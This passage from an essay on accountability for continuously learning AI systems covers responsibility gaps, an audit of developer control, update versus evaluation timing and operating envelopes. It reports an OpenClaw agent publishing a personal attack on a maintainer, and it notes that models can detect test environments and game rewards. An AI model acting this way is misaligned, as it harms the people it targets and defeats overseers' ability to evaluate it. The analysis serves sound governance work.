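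It also matters how specific those warnings were. Executives who refused to pay for a test comparing scores between towns knew what kind of harm it was meant to catch. If nobody had thought of such a test, tracing would support only a more general charge, for example that the executives left the engineers no time to look for problems.

### Taking a risk that nobody can measure

Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, describe a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car during the seizure and did not know when one would come. But she knew she might have one, weighed that risk against her wish to drive, and set off. Lauwaert and Oimann think this makes her responsible for the injury, though she does not necessarily deserve severe punishment. They hold that the three usual conditions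 of moral responsibility are enough, even when the person cannot control what follows.

They apply this mainly to users, such as a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon or the owner of a self-driving car. For a credit-scoring network, it often fits the supplier's executives better. A lender may know little about how the supplier tests its updates, and a loan officer may have no say in whether to use the network. The supplier's executives know more about the risk and expect to profit from it. Profit alone does not make anyone responsible, but it makes it harder for the executives to complain that answering for the risk is unfair.

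However, the driver knows what kind of accident a seizure can cause, whereas a system that keeps learning might do a kind of harm that nobody has imagined. Lauwaert and Oimann concede that there may be a responsibility gap when the consequences are unforeseeable. But the executives may know that they can't foresee what the system will do. A person who mixes unlabelled chemicals in a shared kitchen doesn't know whether they will burn, explode or do nothing, which is why she shouldn't mix them there. If engineers tell the executives that they cannot say what the network will become after six months, the executives can no longer use that ignorance as a complete excuse.

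Knowingly taking a risk is not always wrong, though. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who point out that society accepts that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse even when everyone took reasonable precautions. So an executive who releases a learning system owes an explanation of why the risk was worth taking, but she deserves blame only if the risk was unreasonable. One test is whether a version that no longer learned after release would have served customers nearly as well.

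Somebody also has to decide what counts as reasonable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against leaving this to engineers, who may honestly believe they did everything possible. They note that courts dealing with medical negligence have moved away from relying only on other doctors' opinions.

### Accepting the role

A person can also become responsible by accepting a job. Lauwaert and Oimann call this role responsibility and give the example of a teacher, who has to provide a safe place to learn. Van de Poel and Sand go further and argue that people can reasonably take responsibility for things still beyond their control. They mention Nelson Mandela and Greta Thunberg, who committed themselves to causes without first asking how much they could influence. Such people reverse the usual order and try to gain control because they have taken responsibility.

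Van de Poel and Sand regard many such commitments as admirable but not morally required. An executive is in a different position, because she has accepted a paid post whose duties include deciding how the company manages risk. Van de Poel and Sand quote the political theorist Robert Goodin, who says that a person responsible for seeing to it that something happens must satisfy herself that some process will bring it about, check from time to time that the process still works, and change or replace it if it doesn't. The supplier's chief executive could do all this without understanding the system's weights. She could ask who compares the scores between towns, read the results every month, and halt the learning if the comparisons stop.

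Role-taking only partly challenges Matthias's first premise. It explains how someone can have a duty before she has much control, but it does not make her blameworthy for every harm that follows. If she did what Goodin describes and the network still wronged people in a way nobody could have detected, she has fulfilled her duty.

Accepting responsibility is not enough on its own to make blame fair, because a company could have a junior engineer sign for the network and then blame her when it goes wrong. After accepting responsibility, the executive can gain control by hiring testers or postponing a release, while the engineer can do so only if someone above her agrees.

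### The company as the responsible party

Another reply is that responsibility belongs to the company itself. The philosopher Peter French argued in the 1970s that a company's internal decision structure makes it a moral person in its own right. Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a related view, summarised by Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, that organisations can make decisions none of their members directly supports because they follow collective procedures.

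Suppose the supplier releases a system only if its tests, monitoring and staffing are all adequate, and three executives decide each point by majority vote. One thinks the tests are inadequate, another the monitoring, and the third the staffing. Each point passes by two votes to one, so the supplier releases the system. If it then hurts someone, each executive can truthfully say that she would not have released it if she had decided alone.

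The philosopher David Copp argued that an organisation must be a moral agent because all its members may have an excuse. If no individual is to blame, but it is implausible that nobody is, then the organisation must be to blame. Applied to learning machines, this argument contradicts Matthias's third premise, that nobody else has the necessary control, because the company chose the learning method, hired the staff and set the release procedure, even if no single person did all three.

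Even if the company is responsible, an executive may need to answer as well, because a company can explain itself only through people. A regulator that wants to know why the monitoring was inadequate needs to question someone who knows. Penalties on the company may also have little effect on those who run it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that liability gives a weak incentive to companies that can easily afford to pay.

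Executives remain individually responsible even when the company is also held responsible. Van de Poel and Sand discuss a case in which three people, unaware of one another, each pour a substance into a lake, and any two of the amounts would be enough to poison it. Each can say that the lake would have been poisoned without her, but van de Poel and Sand still consider all three responsible. Similarly, executives who vote unanimously for a reckless release cannot excuse themselves by saying the others would have outvoted them. And the three executives who each doubted something different should answer for keeping a procedure that let their doubts cancel out.

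### Which responsibility gaps a senior manager can fill

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps, the gap in culpability. They also think large organisations created such gaps before learning machines existed. The right-hand column below applies their distinctions to senior managers.

| Gap | What is missing | What a senior manager can do |
|---|---|---|
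| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for the harm | Accept blame for her own wrongdoing, such as releasing a system that she knew nobody could sufficiently predict |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to others | Explain why the company released the system and kept it running, though not a score that nobody understands |
| Public accountability | Public officials who can explain their decisions to a forum | Give officials who use the system the information they need, while they continue to answer for their own decisions |
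| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | Accept the duty herself and provide the staff, time and authority that others need to fulfil theirs |

Active responsibility concerns what people do before any harm occurs, so it is the kind of responsibility a senior manager can do most about. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a manager who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that limiting their harmful effects is not her job. She may have all the power she needs to limit those effects and never use it. If it is made clear that she will have to answer for them, she has a reason to see limiting them as her job.

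A manager can do least about the gap in culpability. If she took every reasonable precaution, blaming her would be unfair and would hide the gap. The theory of Grote and colleagues is therefore easier to defend as a rule about accountability than as a rule about blame.

### Whether a gap would matter

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) cites two philosophers who doubt that there is much of a problem to solve. Königs questions whether responsibility gaps are harmful, since existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. Tigard denies that AI creates such a gap and proposes a forward-looking responsibility for putting things right.

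Lauwaert and Oimann are sceptical for another reason. They discuss two purposes of holding someone responsible, preventing the harm from happening again and affirming the victim's dignity. A programmer can do the first by repairing the faulty system, without anyone being punished, and a community can honour a victim in other ways, such as with a funeral. So even if there were a responsibility gap, it would not necessarily be a moral disaster.

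The sceptics are right that a harm can be tolerable even when nobody is to blame for it. If the supplier repairs the network and compensates the applicants whom the network wrongly turned away, many of them may not care whether anyone deserves blame. But someone has to discover the problem, pay for the repair and find those applicants. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people have less incentive to prevent wrongs when they can legitimately avoid blame for them. So the sceptics' remedies work best in a company where somebody already has to answer for carrying them out.

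Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also think the debate has concentrated on the wrong problem, and they are more concerned about what they call control gaps. A machine or an organisation has a control gap when it can cause things to happen but lacks the moral control it ought to have, or at least imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. The credit-scoring network, for example, can keep a family from buying a house but cannot consider whether it is treating them fairly. They argue that there is a duty to close such gaps until the risk is morally acceptable, and suggest meaningful human control, safety engineering, social control, or artificial agents that have moral agency of their own as ways to do it.

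An advantage of this approach is that it applies before anyone gets hurt. A network might run for a year with a serious control gap and harm nobody, which would leave an inquiry into blame with nothing to investigate. But a duty to close control gaps is of little use unless it belongs to particular people. In a company, those people must include the executives, because engineers need time and staff from them to provide human control or safety engineering.

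### A theorem about when accountability is impossible

Tibebu and Shemtaga go further than Matthias, because they try to prove mathematically that no fair allocation of responsibility exists for some groups of people and AI agents. They require an allocation to satisfy four axioms:

- **Attributability:** someone can bear responsibility for an outcome only if her actions affected it.
- **Foreseeability Bound:** her share of responsibility cannot exceed the probability of the outcome, given her action and what she knew.
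- **Non-Vacuity:** at least one share must reach some minimum size.
- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem concerns feedback loops that include both people and AI agents, such as when a model advises a doctor and then adapts to her response. Tibebu and Shemtaga give each AI agent a score for "compound autonomy", the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let $\hat{\Lambda}$ be the lowest score among the AI agents in such loops, and let $n$ be the total number of people and AI agents in the smallest loop.

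Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member of the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above $1-\hat{\Lambda}$. By the Foreseeability Bound, no member's share can exceed that amount, so all the shares together cannot exceed $n(1-\hat{\Lambda})$. Completeness requires them to add up to 1, which is impossible when

$$\hat{\Lambda} > 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

In one of Tibebu and Shemtaga's invented examples, a trading system has a smallest loop of three members and a lowest score of 0.621. The shares of responsibility can add up to as much as 1.137, so a fair allocation is possible. If the score rises to 0.7, the shares can add up to only 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Their simulations of 3,000 random systems agreed with the theorem. They acknowledge that this shows the model is consistent, not that it describes real companies.

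A company that sells a continuously learning system may well have the kind of feedback loop that Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem requires. In credit scoring, the network scores an applicant, a loan officer decides, and the repayments train the network. But the theorem covers only systems whose feedback settles into a single equilibrium, and the credit-scoring network could settle into more than one, because the town's scores recover only if the lender keeps lending there.

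A more serious problem is that the proof assumes people outside the loop cannot affect the outcomes in question, so Attributability rules them out. Tibebu and Shemtaga justify this by saying that an outsider's action does not change the equations describing the loop's members. But it can change what goes into those equations. A chief executive who never sees an individual score can still halt the learning or pay for a test, and either would change which loans the lender refuses. The theorem therefore leaves out the people to whom Grote and colleagues want to shift accountability.

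The limit on foreseeability is also doubtful. An executive may not know which applicants the network will wrongly refuse and still be almost certain that it will wrongly refuse some. So if the outcome is described as "the network turned away creditworthy people", she could foresee it, however independently the network behaves.

Completeness is the least suitable axiom for accountability understood as an obligation to explain. It treats responsibility as a fixed quantity, so one person's share leaves less for everyone else. But an engineer and an executive can each owe a full explanation of what they did. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves mention a legal doctrine that lets courts hold each of several defendants liable for the whole harm. Completeness also rules out pure accidents, such as the loss of Matthias's Mars vehicle.

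Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. A company can accept the theorem and still be accountable if it answers as a body and its managers each explain their own decisions. The theorem is still a reason not to divide blame for a feedback loop into neat percentages.

### When nobody can answer

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) reach a similarly pessimistic conclusion in *No One to Blame*. They looked for conditions that make accountability for AI unachievable "regardless of effort". They analysed 15 papers, then re-examined 27 interviews with AI professionals that they had conducted for a broader project on accountability, and derived 20 conditions in nine categories.

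Three categories concern institutions: responsibility spread across too many people and companies, actors who cannot be penalized, and rules that are unclear or unknown to the people building the systems. Three concern technology: decisions that nobody can explain or trace, AI agents without moral capacities, and systems that change too fast for humans to oversee or outlast the arrangements for overseeing them. The last three concern attitudes and incentives: shifting blame, describing AI as beyond anyone's control, and putting profit first.

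Continuous learning makes the loss of oversight over time especially likely. One interviewee wondered whether a developer was still accountable for a model that had been "learning on its own over the past six months". Nguyen and colleagues also count staff changes and gradual shifts in users' behaviour as part of this condition, so a company could lose track of a system even if each engineer did her job well.

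The researchers turned the conditions into 20 questions, applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people can run on their own computers, and found 17 of the conditions. After a volunteer who maintains a popular programming library rejected code from an OpenClaw agent, the agent published a personal attack on the volunteer. It used a human-sounding identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it.

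A company with a board, a payroll and named executives is much easier to hold to account than an anonymous operator. Nguyen and colleagues accept that their choice of such an autonomous system may partly explain the high count. They also qualify their claim about effort, saying that accountability is unachievable only while the existing arrangement of people, systems and institutions persists, and that new rules or incentives would change most of the conditions. No reform can make an AI agent answer for itself, because it cannot experience punishment or remorse. In that case, they suggest making people liable regardless of fault or restricting where the system may operate.

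One of their conditions, "nominal responsibility", is directly relevant to senior managers. It applies when someone is formally responsible for a system but lacks the authority to intervene. The evidence for it is thin, with three passages in the papers and three in the interviews, but the danger it describes is real when accountability moves upwards. The supplier might, for example, appoint a chief AI officer to answer for the network, while the head of sales decides when to release updates and the finance director decides whether to pay for testing. The new officer would have no more control than the engineers, and none of the arguments for holding executives responsible would apply to her.

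## How to check whether developers have the conditions for control

Before a company can apply the rule, it has to find out whether its developers have the conditions for control. Grote and colleagues make accountability for a continuously learning system depend on whether those conditions "can be established", but give no threshold or procedure for deciding this. The five-step check below is based on their definition of control as understanding, prediction and influence, but they did not propose it, and its pass marks are matters of judgement.

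An assessor judges what developers can do on the day of the check. A promise to hire testers next quarter doesn't count, because those testers couldn't help if the system went wrong tomorrow.

Two assessors can be expected to agree only if they answer the same question about the same thing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a safety policy with a threshold that is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met this threshold, although its report on its newest model, dated the day before, had concluded that the model did not meet it. Both statements can be true, because the announcement was based on expected future models and the company's overall rate of progress. Assessors should therefore write down the version, period, sample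 and pass mark before seeing any evidence.

### The five steps

| Step | Evidence to ask for | A failed answer |
|---|---|---|
| What changes after release, how often, and from whose data? | A dated list of all updates in the past three months, including changes to stored memory, with the source of the data for each | "It improves all the time", or a list that leaves out memory because the weights stayed fixed |
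| Can developers explain a change in behaviour? | Explanations of three changes that the assessor chose, each with an experiment that supports it | A plausible story that nobody has tested |
| Did they predict the last several changes? | Forecasts written before each of the last ten updates, next to the results | Forecasts written afterwards, or so vague that any result would fit |
| Can they stop the learning, restore an earlier version and narrow the task? | A timed drill of all three | A written procedure that nobody has tried |
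| Can they do so without permission, and do they have enough time and staff? | Records of past pauses, staff rotas, and interviews with whoever last paused the system | An engineer who must first persuade the head of sales |

An assessor can check the list of updates without understanding the system. On several days of her choosing, she computes checksums for the weights and the memory store. A checksum is a short code that changes whenever a file changes. If a checksum changes between two days and the list shows no update, the developers don't know what is changing. For the credit-scoring network, she would also ask which lenders' customers supplied the repayment data, because data from one lender's borrowers could be changing the scores of another lender's applicants.

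To test the engineers' explanations, she should choose changes in the system's behavior found through users' complaints and by running old and current versions on the same inputs. If the supplier's engineers believe that scores in one town fell because a factory closed, they can retrain a copy of the network without the repayment records from after the closure. If the copy still gives the town low scores, their explanation is wrong or incomplete.

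They don't have to explain what every weight does. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor trained Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In their simplified version, the model earns 0.75 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when she rejects it, and gets nothing if it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

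$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by making only those suggestions with more than a 25 per cent chance of acceptance. The engineers left it to the training process to work out how the model would estimate that chance. They could still say what would make the model more cautious, namely a larger penalty for rejection, and that is the kind of understanding a developer needs in order to correct a system. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28 per cent higher, which is the direction the reward would lead one to expect.

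Forecasts are harder to judge, because developers can be right by luck. Someone with an even chance of getting each forecast right has about a 19 per cent chance of getting at least four out of five right, but only about a 5 per cent chance of getting at least eight out of ten. Eight out of ten is therefore a more informative pass mark, although these figures assume that successive updates are independent, which they rarely are. The assessor also has to limit how vague a forecast can be, for instance by requiring the supplier's engineers to forecast each town's approval rate to within two percentage points. If users discover an important change that no forecast covered, it should count as a miss. Otherwise the engineers could pass by forecasting only what they already understand.

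The drill matters because formal control can fail when somebody needs it. Grote and colleagues mention the crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, whose pilots could not override flawed software. An assessor should therefore watch the engineers restore last month's network and time them. If they need three days and the lender scores 1,000 applications a day, a faulty network would score another 3,000 before they finished.

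Authority can be unclear even when everyone agrees that somebody should act. Schmitt (2026) argues in *Strategic Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the C-Suite* that companies respond more slowly to AI risks when they add AI to the duties of executives who already have other work. He calls this "governance lag" and thinks it gets worse when several executives share the job and have to coordinate. If an engineer needs three executives to agree before she can pause a system's learning, she lacks the authority to pause it, even if all three are sympathetic.

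An assessor can calculate whether a team has enough time and staff to review updates. A system that updates every five hours does so about 34 times a week. If an engineer needs four hours to review an update properly, the reviews take about 134 hours a week, which is more than three full-time jobs. A team with only one reviewer fails this step, however skilled that reviewer is.

Developers who pass all five steps can fairly answer for the system. If they cannot say what is changing, cannot stop the learning, or need permission to stop it, accountability passes to senior management. Developers who fail only on explanation or prediction can still answer for the system if they are free to stop the learning at any time.

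### When updates arrive faster than test results

Suppose the supplier updates its network every five hours, and a full evaluation takes 72 hours. The engineers release a version and start evaluating it at the same moment. If $U$ is the time between updates and $E$ the length of the evaluation, the number of further versions they release before the result arrives is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{E}{U} \right\rfloor = \left\lfloor \frac{72}{5} \right\rfloor = 14.$$

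The result then applies to a network that the lender stopped using 67 hours earlier. If that network had a fault that survived the later updates, the lender would have scored about 3,000 applicants with the fault in place by then.

With more computers, the supplier could evaluate every version by running 14 or 15 evaluations at once, but each result would still arrive 72 hours after the version appeared. If it could run only one evaluation at a time, the delay could be much longer. The evaluation already under way would miss a fault that appeared in the second version, at hour 5. The engineers would begin the next evaluation at hour 72 and get the result at hour 144, nearly six days after the fault appeared.

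Developers could wait for each result before releasing another version. That would reduce the number of updates in 30 days from 144 to 10 and delay any repair that depended on retraining. It can also make training less reliable. Jackson and colleagues explain that Cursor updates its coding agent Composer quickly so that nearly all the training data come from the version being trained. Training on reactions to an older version is harder, and engineers are more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. So a company that slows its releases may also have to train less between them.

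Another option is to run a shorter test before every update and the full evaluation only, say, once a week. Some faults will then get through. If one update in a hundred is harmful and the short test catches four out of five of those, the supplier will release a harmful update about once every three and a half months.

Short tests can also miss gradual decline if engineers compare each version only with the one before. Suppose they reject any version that is more than 1 per cent less accurate than its predecessor. Fourteen updates that each reduce accuracy by 0.5 per cent would all pass, yet together they would reduce it by almost 7 per cent. Engineers could detect this decline with little extra work by also comparing every version with a fixed reference version.

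A model may behave differently when engineers test it. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, said that a model can sometimes detect that it is in an artificial environment and then use tricks to get a better reward. An assessor should therefore ask how closely the short test resembles real use, and whether the engineers have compared its results with records of what happened after release.

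With a staged release, the supplier would use each new version on a small share of applicants and keep everyone else on the last version that passed the full evaluation. If 5 per cent of applicants got the new version, it would score 150 people in 72 hours instead of 3,000. But a small group may not reveal a rare fault. If the network wrongly refused one applicant in a hundred, there would be a 22 per cent chance that it made no such error among the 150. The engineers would also have to run several versions at once and record which one scored each person. The 150 people would bear a risk for everyone else's benefit, probably without knowing it.

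For the credit-scoring network, slower updates seem the best choice. Borrowers usually repay monthly, so the network learns little in five hours that it could not learn in three days. A staged release would help less, because the lender would need months to find out whether the new version had approved the wrong people, and might never find out whether it had refused the wrong ones. Short cycles are more useful for a programming tool, because users react quickly and engineers can learn from each cycle.

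### Cursor's five-hour updates to Composer

Cursor's Composer shows what the check would involve for a real product. According to a course from Daily Dose of DS, a data-science publisher, Cursor described its method in March 2026. Each cycle of learning from users' reactions uses billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and takes about five hours from collecting them to releasing a tested version. Cursor had worked faster with Tab, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. At Tab's speed, a company would release 36 to 48 further versions during a 72-hour evaluation.

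Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. The model's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in users' code, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent, and response times fell by 10.3 per cent. These are real improvements, but they don't show whether the code was safe, since a user can keep an edit for months before anyone finds a security flaw in it.

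Cursor's engineers would do well on the first step because they know what changes, how often and from whose data. They would also do fairly well on explanation. They traced Composer's invalid commands and excessive clarifying questions to flaws in their own training method, and they stopped the invalid commands by counting them as failures. However, the company chose which cases to publish, so an assessor would want to choose her own.

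The engineers were weakest at prediction, because they foresaw neither habit. The published account also does not cover who can halt an update or whether anyone has had to restore an older version quickly. On this evidence, Cursor's engineers have partial control. Whether they could fairly be held responsible for Composer depends on whether they are free to stop it.

Jackson and colleagues argue for learning from real users even though it increases the risk of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get work done and are less forgiving, so each attempt to cheat effectively becomes a bug report. This argument is convincing when the user is also the person harmed. A programmer soon notices that an agent keeps asking questions instead of editing her code, but a loan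 officer may never notice that the network has turned away a creditworthy applicant, who isn't a user of the network.

An assessor should also check that a published account still applies. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how the later Composer 2.5 was trained with reinforcement learning, or training by reward, in a simulated setting. The assessor would have to ask whether Cursor also updates that version from live use, and how often.

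### When AI writes most of the code

Developers' understanding also depends on how well they know the software around the model, and at some companies they no longer write most of it. Citing Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing, Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September. Engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. In the third quarter, average daily code contributions per engineer were more than 45 times the 2024 figure.

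If an engineer spent the same total time reading code as she did in 2024, code that once got an hour of her attention would now get 80 seconds. She may well spend more time reading now that she writes less, but she cannot spend 45 times as much. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produced. Employees have responded by monitoring the agents' work and building tools to see what the agents are doing.

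A learning system's behaviour depends directly on its weights, but code can affect what the system becomes. Composer, for instance, produced invalid commands because Cursor's software had discarded certain training examples. An engineer who had written that code herself might remember the choice and quickly suspect it. If an agent had written it and she had approved it after a short look, she would have to discover that the choice existed before she could connect it to the model's behaviour.

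Grote and colleagues discuss a related danger, known since the 1980s as the "ironies of automation", in which people must take over when a system designed to outperform them fails. In the crash of Air France Flight 447, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the flight computers handed control to the pilots, and the pilots could not make sense of the situation in time. An engineer who normally supervises agents could be in a similar position when she has to repair a fault that the agents cannot.

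Still, developers have not necessarily lost control of code that AI wrote. Engineers have always maintained code written by colleagues who left years ago, and an AI agent can explain unfamiliar code, write tests for it and search it faster than a person can. Montoro also points out that the filing does not define a "contribution" or state how much of Claude's code goes into use without human changes. An assessor can therefore learn little from the percentage about how well a particular engineer understands a particular program.

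She can test that directly by picking a recently changed part of the software that controls learning, such as the code that calculates rewards, and asking the engineer who approved it to predict what a specific alteration will do. They then make the alteration in a copy and compare the result with the prediction. The engineer should be allowed to use their usual AI tools, which would be available in an emergency, but should also do one exercise without them in case the emergency is a fault in the tools.

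The assessor should also find out how much of the other evidence came from the same model. Anthropic uses Claude in its code review, automated evaluations and safety audits, as well as in programming. If one model writes the code, reviews it and evaluates the result, the same blind spot could affect all three, so a person should recheck a sample by another method.

Anthropic treats human understanding as a condition of safety. *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026) reports from an amended filing that the company does not expect to be able to let Claude safely build successive frontier models entirely on its own, without meaningful human oversight or understanding. The company also warned that its measurements of progress arrive late, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened, which is much the same difficulty as in the 72-hour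 evaluation but across a whole research programme.

### False answers, and who should run the check

Engineers and executives both have reasons to give false answers about how much control the engineers have. Engineers who expect trouble may claim that nobody could understand the system, so that executives answer for it. Executives may certify that the engineers have full control in order to shift responsibility to them. Grote and colleagues expect this kind of behaviour whenever people negotiate only for themselves.

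A company can discourage engineers from disclaiming control by attaching a consequence to it. If the supplier's engineers report that they can't explain the network's changes, the company stops the learning until they can, or narrows what the network may do. Engineers who want to keep releasing updates then have a reason not to exaggerate their ignorance. The company should also require them to name the missing condition, such as two more staff or a test, before any harm occurs. An engineer who asked for a test before an accident and has the refusal in writing has a stronger case than one who first mentions her lack of control afterwards.

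Some engineers might fail the exercises on purpose, so the assessor can compare their results with their ordinary work. If a team found the cause of nine of its last ten customer complaints within a day but cannot explain any of the three changes she picked, she should ask why.

False certification by managers needs a different remedy. A certificate should name the executive who signed it and include the forecasts and drill times, so that others can see the evidence behind it. Engineers should be able to attach objections without asking the executive first. The assessor, not the company, should choose the day of the drill and the participants, because a manager could otherwise put his best engineer on duty and rehearse with her beforehand. An executive who signs a certificate that the evidence contradicts should answer for the system as if the engineers had failed the check.

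Neither the developers nor the executives who set their deadlines should run the check. An internal audit team can do it if it reports to the board and the executives under review do not decide its budget or its members' careers. For systems that could seriously harm people outside the company, an outside assessor is better, although the assessor's independence is of limited use without access to what is being checked.

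METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently had unusually good access when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and that METR also interviewed employees. METR accepts no payment for such work, but AI companies do give it access to their models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. The researchers had secured the right to report this and to explain whether their findings depended on the redacted evidence. They also found that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

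A company that hires an assessor for a learning system should grant at least those rights, and should let the board and the regulator see all the evidence even if the public cannot. Capable people can read the same evidence differently, so two assessors should separately score a sample of the answers before anyone relies on the result. If they disagree about whether an engineer's explanation passed, they should rewrite the pass mark and score the sample again. The board should order a new check whenever the company starts updating the system more often, adds a new data source or loses the engineers who took part in the last check.

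## Freezing or bounding the system so that developers regain control

If the check shows that the supplier's engineers cannot control the credit-scoring network, accountability does not have to pass to the executives straight away. The engineers may lack control only because the network changes faster than anyone can test it. They could stop it from learning, or limit what it may learn and do, and then repeat the check.

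Moving accountability upwards would not slow the network's changes, and the engineers would still be the people most likely to notice a fault and repair it. So if the company can restore the engineers' control at a bearable cost, the engineers should remain accountable. If the executives refuse to pay, they answer for the refusal and for what the network does in the meantime. A reasonable test of "bearable" is whether the system would still be worth using at that cost. Executives may be tempted to call any cost unbearable, so they should put their estimate in writing and show it to the board.

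Once the engineers freeze the weights and any stored memory, they can finish a 72-hour evaluation and know the result applies to the version in use. They may still not be able to explain why the network gave someone a low score, so freezing restores their ability to predict and influence the system more than their understanding of it.

### The five kinds of operating envelope

In robotics, an envelope is the space that a robot's arm can reach. Factories often mark this space on the floor so that nobody walks into it. The philosopher Luciano Floridi applied the idea more widely. A dishwasher works well because its designers put a simple machine in a closed box. A humanoid robot washing up in an ordinary kitchen would have to handle whatever it found, and might scrub a non-stick pan with an abrasive brush or mistake a tablet computer for a plate.

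Robbins (2019) argues in *AI and the path to envelopment* that people can accept a system whose reasoning they cannot follow if they know five other things about it and use that knowledge to confine it. The last column of the table applies his list to credit scoring.

| Envelope | What it limits | Example from Robbins | Possible limit for the credit-scoring network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The situations in which the system works | A robot vacuum cleaner stays on one floor of a home | Only personal loans below €20,000 |
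| Training data | The examples it learns from | A skin-cancer detector trained mostly on fair skin does poorly on darker skin | Only repayment records that an engineer has checked |
| Input | The information it receives for each decision | A mole classifier accepts only pictures of moles | Twelve named facts about the applicant, without her postcode |
| Output | What it can do | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, can only make legal moves | A score within 10 points of the one from the last fully tested version |
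| Function | The purpose it serves | Cortis analyses emergency calls to detect cardiac arrest | Assessing loan applications, and never choosing whom to target with advertisements |

Output limits are especially useful for a continuously learning system, because they can hold whatever the system learns. Suppose the engineers keep the last fully tested version running alongside the learning one. If the tested version gives an applicant a score of $r$ and the learning version gives her $n$, ordinary code outside the network passes the lender the score

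$$s = \min\bigl(\max(n,\ r-10),\ r+10\bigr).$$

The engineers then know every score to within 10 points without understanding what the network has learned. They can also calculate how much learning could raise the refusal rate. If the lender refuses anyone who scores below 60, learning can turn an approval into a refusal only if the applicant's score from the tested version was at least 60 but below 70. If 8 per cent of applicants are in that range, learning can raise the refusal rate by at most 8 percentage points.

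Other limits are easier to get around. Without postcodes, the network could not mark down applicants from a town directly, but it might do so through the names of their employers.

Some envelopes cost too much to build. For driverless cars, Robbins imagines roads with machine-readable signs and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. He concludes that using a machine is unethical if people cannot build the envelope it needs. That rule seems too strict when a machine without a full envelope is demonstrably safer than the people it replaces. But it would be unfair to hold its developers responsible for everything it did, and the executives who released it would have to justify the remaining risk.

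Robbins also thinks that an opaque algorithm should not decide who gets a loan, because a refused applicant deserves reasons. An envelope gives engineers more control but doesn't explain the refusal to the applicant. A lender that wants to explain its refusals may need a simpler model, or a loan officer who makes the decision and can give the reasons for it.

### How the Danish Business Authority bounded its models

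*Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) describes how one organisation put such limits into practice. The Danish Business Authority, a government agency with about 700 employees, keeps a register of roughly 809,000 companies and checks their documents for mistakes and fraud. The researchers interviewed its staff between August 2018 and October 2020, including everyone in its machine-learning laboratory. They also studied project records and the field diaries of one researcher, a doctoral student whom the agency partly funded.

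The researchers followed eight projects. Three models looked for wrongdoing, namely violations in auditors' statements, breaches of accounting policy on land and buildings, and fraud among newly registered companies. Others read identity documents, checked whether company founding documents were signed, and verified companies' industry codes, a quarter of which were wrong. One predicted bankruptcies, and one was meant to recommend content on the agency's website. Many of the eight were in continuous use when the researchers wrote their paper.

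The signature model was a neural network that estimated the probability that a document was signed. An outside evaluator tested it with a picture of a wooden toy animal, which it classified as a signed document. The laboratory had trained it only on scans and photographs of black-and-white documents, so its output for any other image was unpredictable. The agency added a filter that removes pictures of anything but paper documents before they reach the model. This was much easier than training the network to handle every object someone might photograph, and it worked without anyone having to explain the network's mistake.

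The agency's case workers, who handle companies' filings, also limited the models. They could raise or lower the threshold at which some models flagged a case, or "mute" a model altogether. When they found one model's output useless, they muted it, and the laboratory took it down and retrained it. A case worker also verified every decision a model suggested about a customer. If a company asked why the agency had rejected its document, she could reply that she had looked at it and found no signature. Fraud is harder to verify by looking, so the agency relied on case workers' knowledge of the businesses to check for it.

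The agency's division of work fits the rule that accountability should follow control. The laboratory built prototypes. The case workers evaluated the models, retrained them when necessary, could switch them off, and answered for whether they worked correctly. A steering committee decided which models went into production and when, and would have had to explain a premature release. Outside consultants installed and maintained the models. The bankruptcy model was an exception, since outside advisers used it and the agency accepted no responsibility for the consequences. That would be fair only if the advisers could judge and override its predictions.

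### Why the agency refused online learning

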